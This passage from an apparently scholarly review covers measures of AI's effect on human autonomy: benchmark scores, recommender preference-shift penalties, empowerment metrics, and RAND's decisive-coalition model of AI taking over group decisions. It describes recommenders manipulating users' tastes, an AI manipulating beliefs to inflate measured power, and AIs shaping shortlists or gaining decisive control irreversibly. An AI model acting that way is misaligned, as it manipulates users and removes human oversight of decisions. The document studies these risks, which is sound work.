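A high score shows that a chatbot protects its users' autonomy only if the rewarded behaviour is good for them. An experienced user may want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question. Someone who has thought about two job offers for weeks and asks a chatbot to choose may feel that a refusal overrides her decision to delegate. That conclusion about autonomy also assumes that real conversations resemble the tests, which consist of a single message. In the tests on values, Sturgeon and colleagues avoided moral controversy by simulating users who cared intensely about things like palindromes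 or particular colours, but a chatbot that respects a love of palindromes may still push people towards its own politics.

Comparing the benchmark scores with Sharma and colleagues' trend gives a rough idea of whether the scores predict what happens in real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored much lower than its predecessor on social boundaries (13%, down from 52%) and somewhat lower on leaving important decisions to the user (54%, down from 68%). That fits the rise in disempowerment potential from the summer of 2025. But the new model scored higher on correcting misinformation (71%, up from 52%), and the potential for distorted beliefs also rose. The trend has many other possible causes, so this comparison is weak evidence. The benchmark's misinformation tests may also be too easy, since the simulated users don't ask for confirmation of the false statement or argue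 when corrected.

Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as an objective measure of agency and call for randomised trials of the behaviours. The Turkish classroom experiment, which compared hints with answers, was close to such a trial for one of the behaviours. But its students often just asked for the answer, whereas the benchmark's simulated students ask not to be told it. A chatbot that follows instructions could therefore score well on the benchmark and still give the answer to every real student who asks for it.

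## Measures proposed but not yet tested on people

In most of the studies so far, researchers started with something they could record, such as clicks, signatures or test scores, and then had to work out what it showed about autonomy. Some theorists have instead started by defining what they want to measure as a mathematical quantity, leaving the data for later. Three of these proposals concern how far a system moves people's preferences, how much people's actions affect what happens, and who has the power to settle a decision. None has yet produced a measurement of lost autonomy in real people.

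### How far preferences drift

A recommender trained to keep people engaged for a long time has an incentive to change what they like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. If a video app has endless football clips and hardly any about beekeeping, it will do better if its beekeepers turn into football fans. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect such changes before a company releases a new recommender:

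1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer their preferences and how these change.
2. Use the model to simulate the same users with the new recommender and with a baseline.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of preferences.

The ideal baseline would be how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything on offer. Since nobody can do that, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts. The distance is the sum, over all the items a user chose, of

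value to her with the recommender's influence − value to her after random recommendations.

Suppose a woman picks ten football clips that the recommender offered her, and values each at 0.9. If she would have valued each at 0.5 after using a random feed, the distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4. The formula covers only what she chose, so if she also lost interest in politics and stopped picking political clips, that loss would not add to the distance.

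Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users whose true preferences they had programmed and therefore knew. The distances below are calculated from their published averages.

| What the recommender maximised | Value of chosen items to users | Value by "natural" preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
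| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The penalty removed most of the drift but also reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers deliberately built a simulated world in which a recommender could do better by changing people's preferences. The results are therefore evidence that the measure can detect manipulation, but not of how much real recommenders manipulate people.

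In the simulation, the model's estimates of users' preferences put the long-run recommender's distance at 3.53, when the true figure was 8.58, and the penalised recommender's at 1.54, when it was 0.71. The estimates ranked the two correctly but missed more than half of the larger shift. With real users, researchers would have only the estimates and no true figures to compare them with, so they could not discover this error.

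Researchers can check whether the model predicts people's next choices, but different preferences can lead to the same choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that choices depend on how much more someone values one item than another, multiplied by how consistently she acts on her preferences. If she values football 0.4 more than politics and has a consistency of 1, she picks football about 60% of the time. She picks it just as often if she values it only 0.1 more but has a consistency of 4. A change in her clicks could therefore mean that her tastes have changed, or only that she acts on them more consistently.

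### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, favour penalising the wrong kind of shift but are unconvinced by the use of random recommendations as the baseline. Random recommendations aren't neutral, because they reflect what the platform stocks. If four-fifths of the videos are celebrity gossip, most of a random feed will be too.

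Ashton and Franklin's main objection, which would apply to any baseline, is that the size of a shift in someone's preferences doesn't show whether the person would welcome it. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes this weren't so, because it means missing out on a lot of good food. A recipe app that cured the dislike would cause a large, welcome shift. A feed that gave someone a taste for online betting might cause an equally large one. To tell the two apart, they argue, researchers have to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to come to love opera by going to performances, but not because an app had quietly filled her feed with it.

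Asking what a person would want with full information and plenty of time to reflect may not let researchers avoid meta-preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that these ideal conditions are themselves a choice about which of a person's preferences should count. A similar problem arises in the mathematical framework that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out for people whose preferences an AI can change. The same event can be good by a person's old preferences and bad by her new ones, and somebody still has to decide which to use.

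Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change them too. If a feed first convinced a man that betting is a mark of intelligence, he would approve of his new betting habit. Critics raised much the same objection to Frankfurt's account.

Recording meta-preferences in advance would reduce this problem. Researchers could ask users which interests they would like to gain, keep or lose, then randomly assign each user to the recommender or a baseline feed for several months. At the end, they would measure how far users' interests had moved towards their stated wishes and how far away from them. The disclosure test could then show whether users accepted the changes they hadn't foreseen.

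Some of the other data already exist. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a public dataset of video recommendations that includes randomly chosen videos, so researchers can study how people respond to videos that a recommender didn't select. The baseline, though, would require people to use a random feed long enough to change their tastes, and few would put up with that. The chronological feeds in the experiments on Facebook and X are a more practical substitute.

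### How much a person's actions can change

The proposal closest to Raz's concern with people's options comes from robotics. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general-purpose goal for animals and machines. They noted that players of the board game Othello tend to do better when they have more moves available, and they wanted to measure that kind of advantage in any situation. They defined empowerment as

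the maximum of I(actions; later state).

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing a person's actions would reduce uncertainty about what happens afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do rather than on what she does. Klyubin and colleagues measured the later state through the agent's own senses, while researchers since then have often used the state of the world.

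Suppose a student uses a college website to request one of four courses: maths, physics, history or art.

| What the website does | Courses she could end up in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every request | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Puts maths and physics applicants in physics, and the others in history | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Ignores the request and picks a course at random | 4 | 0 bits |
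| Always swaps maths with art and physics with history | 4 | 2 bits |

The second website still gives her four buttons to press but halves the number of outcomes she can bring about, so she loses one bit. With the third, all four courses remain possible, but her choice makes no difference. Counting the possible outcomes would miss this loss.

The last website is worse for her than its score indicates. It gives her history when she asks for physics, but her empowerment is unchanged because someone who knew about the swaps could still get into any course.

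Empowerment also treats every difference a person can make as equally valuable. Klyubin and colleagues note that being able to produce a flash of light in the dark raises an agent's empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example. A person has four possible goals, three moves, and seven switches that she doesn't care about. One assistant blocks all her goals but lets her flip one switch or none at each move. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits. A better assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can then reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, which makes 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised her empowerment would therefore pick the first assistant,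 even though it blocks all her goals.

A chatbot with forty voices and a hundred colour schemes, but only one view on every political question, would be a milder case.

### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest measuring power by the goals someone could attain. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. With the settings they favour,

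power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …).

If we ignore the discount, a person who could certainly reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she had only a 50% chance of reaching each, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power would be 0 bits, less than the 1 bit she would get from two certain goals. The switches add nothing to her power because they serve no goal.

Someone still has to list the possible goals and predict how people would pursue them. Even with a perfect list, the measure would miss authenticity, since a student whose feed gave her the wish to study physics has as much power as one who formed the wish herself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists strategic manipulation of people's beliefs among the things an AI might do to increase human power. People can also gain autonomy by giving up options, as many participants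 in the screen-time experiment seem to have done when they locked themselves out of their apps.

To apply any of this to real users, researchers would need to know what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a calculation that uses only two figures from usage records: p, how often users achieve the goal they were pursuing, and q, how often they would achieve it by chance. The result,

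p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is a minimum for how much events reveal about what users wanted. Suppose there are four possible goals and each session achieves exactly one of them, so that q is 25%. If users get what they want 90% of the time, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2, and if they get it 60% of the time, it is 0.40 bits.

But if users never get what they want, the formula gives 0.42 bits, slightly more than for a 60% success rate, because outcomes that always differ from what users want still reveal something about their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that revealing a goal isn't the same as attaining it, and the success rate is probably more useful. Researchers could ask a random sample of users to state their goal before each session, check afterwards whether they reached it, and compare them with people randomly assigned to work without the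 AI.

### Assistants trained to empower people

Some researchers already train AI on versions of empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between later states and the actions people actually take, rather than the maximum possible. This would be an odd measure of autonomy, because a student who has wanted to study physics since she was ten, and always requests it, would score zero on the enrolment website since her choice was never in doubt.

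Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a related idea to a coding assistant. The assistant learned to complete code that a language model found predictable and to stop where the next step was uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use it than a version without this training that was limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other version's, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9). The difference in deletions is weak evidence because the trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long.

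The study measured what programmers liked and accepted, but didn't test whether they had more control over the finished program. Predictable code can also be important. A default security setting may be easy to predict yet matter far more than an unusual variable name, and an assistant that fills it in makes the programmer less likely to think about it.

Helping one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase one simulated person's effective empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, these assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. An office assistant that books all the good meeting rooms for a manager might have a similar effect,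 and researchers who measured only the manager's options would count it as a success.

### Who can settle a decision

People also make decisions together, and an AI could weaken a group's control without changing any member's skills or values. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

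Take a hiring committee of three that decides by majority vote.

| Members | Minimal decisive coalitions |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cara | Ana + Ben, Ana + Cara, Ben + Cara |
| Ana, Ben and an AI | Ana + Ben, Ana + AI, Ben + AI |
| Ana and two AIs | Ana + first AI, Ana + second AI, both AIs |
| One AI alone | The AI |

When a second AI joins, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, but for the first time the AIs can hire someone even if every human on the committee objects. The last row shows the model's end state, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would fit the same formal description, so it matters who is in the coalition.

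An AI can take control of a decision by choosing the options, even if it has no vote and no person loses theirs. If an AI draws up the shortlist before Ana, Ben and Cara meet, the coalitions in their final vote are all human, so analyzing only that vote would miss the AI's influence. Researchers would have to treat the shortlisting as a decision too.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. These are reasonable predictions, but counting coalitions can't show whether they are true or how close an organisation is to the point of no return.

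Another weakness is that people can have formal power without using any judgment. Ana counts as a full member of her coalitions even if she approves whatever the AI recommends without reading it. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how much time people have to decide, how many tasks the AI handles, and how often people override its recommendations, though override rates are as ambiguous as the reliance measures.

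Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems reduce the number of humans in decisive coalitions or shape the options that reach them. They also want organisations to track these coalitions over time and check their own ability to return decisions to humans. They suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas. RAND is developing "agency audits" for new AI models.

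To turn the model into a usable measure, researchers would need records from real organisations of who could approve or block each decision, which options an AI had removed, and when people overruled it. They could also add a few randomly chosen applicants from the AI's rejects to a hiring committee's shortlist, without saying which ones. If the committee picked them about as often as the AI's choices, the AI had been ruling out people the committee would have wanted. To test reversibility, an employer could switch the AI off for a week in randomly selected offices and see whether staff could still do the hiring.
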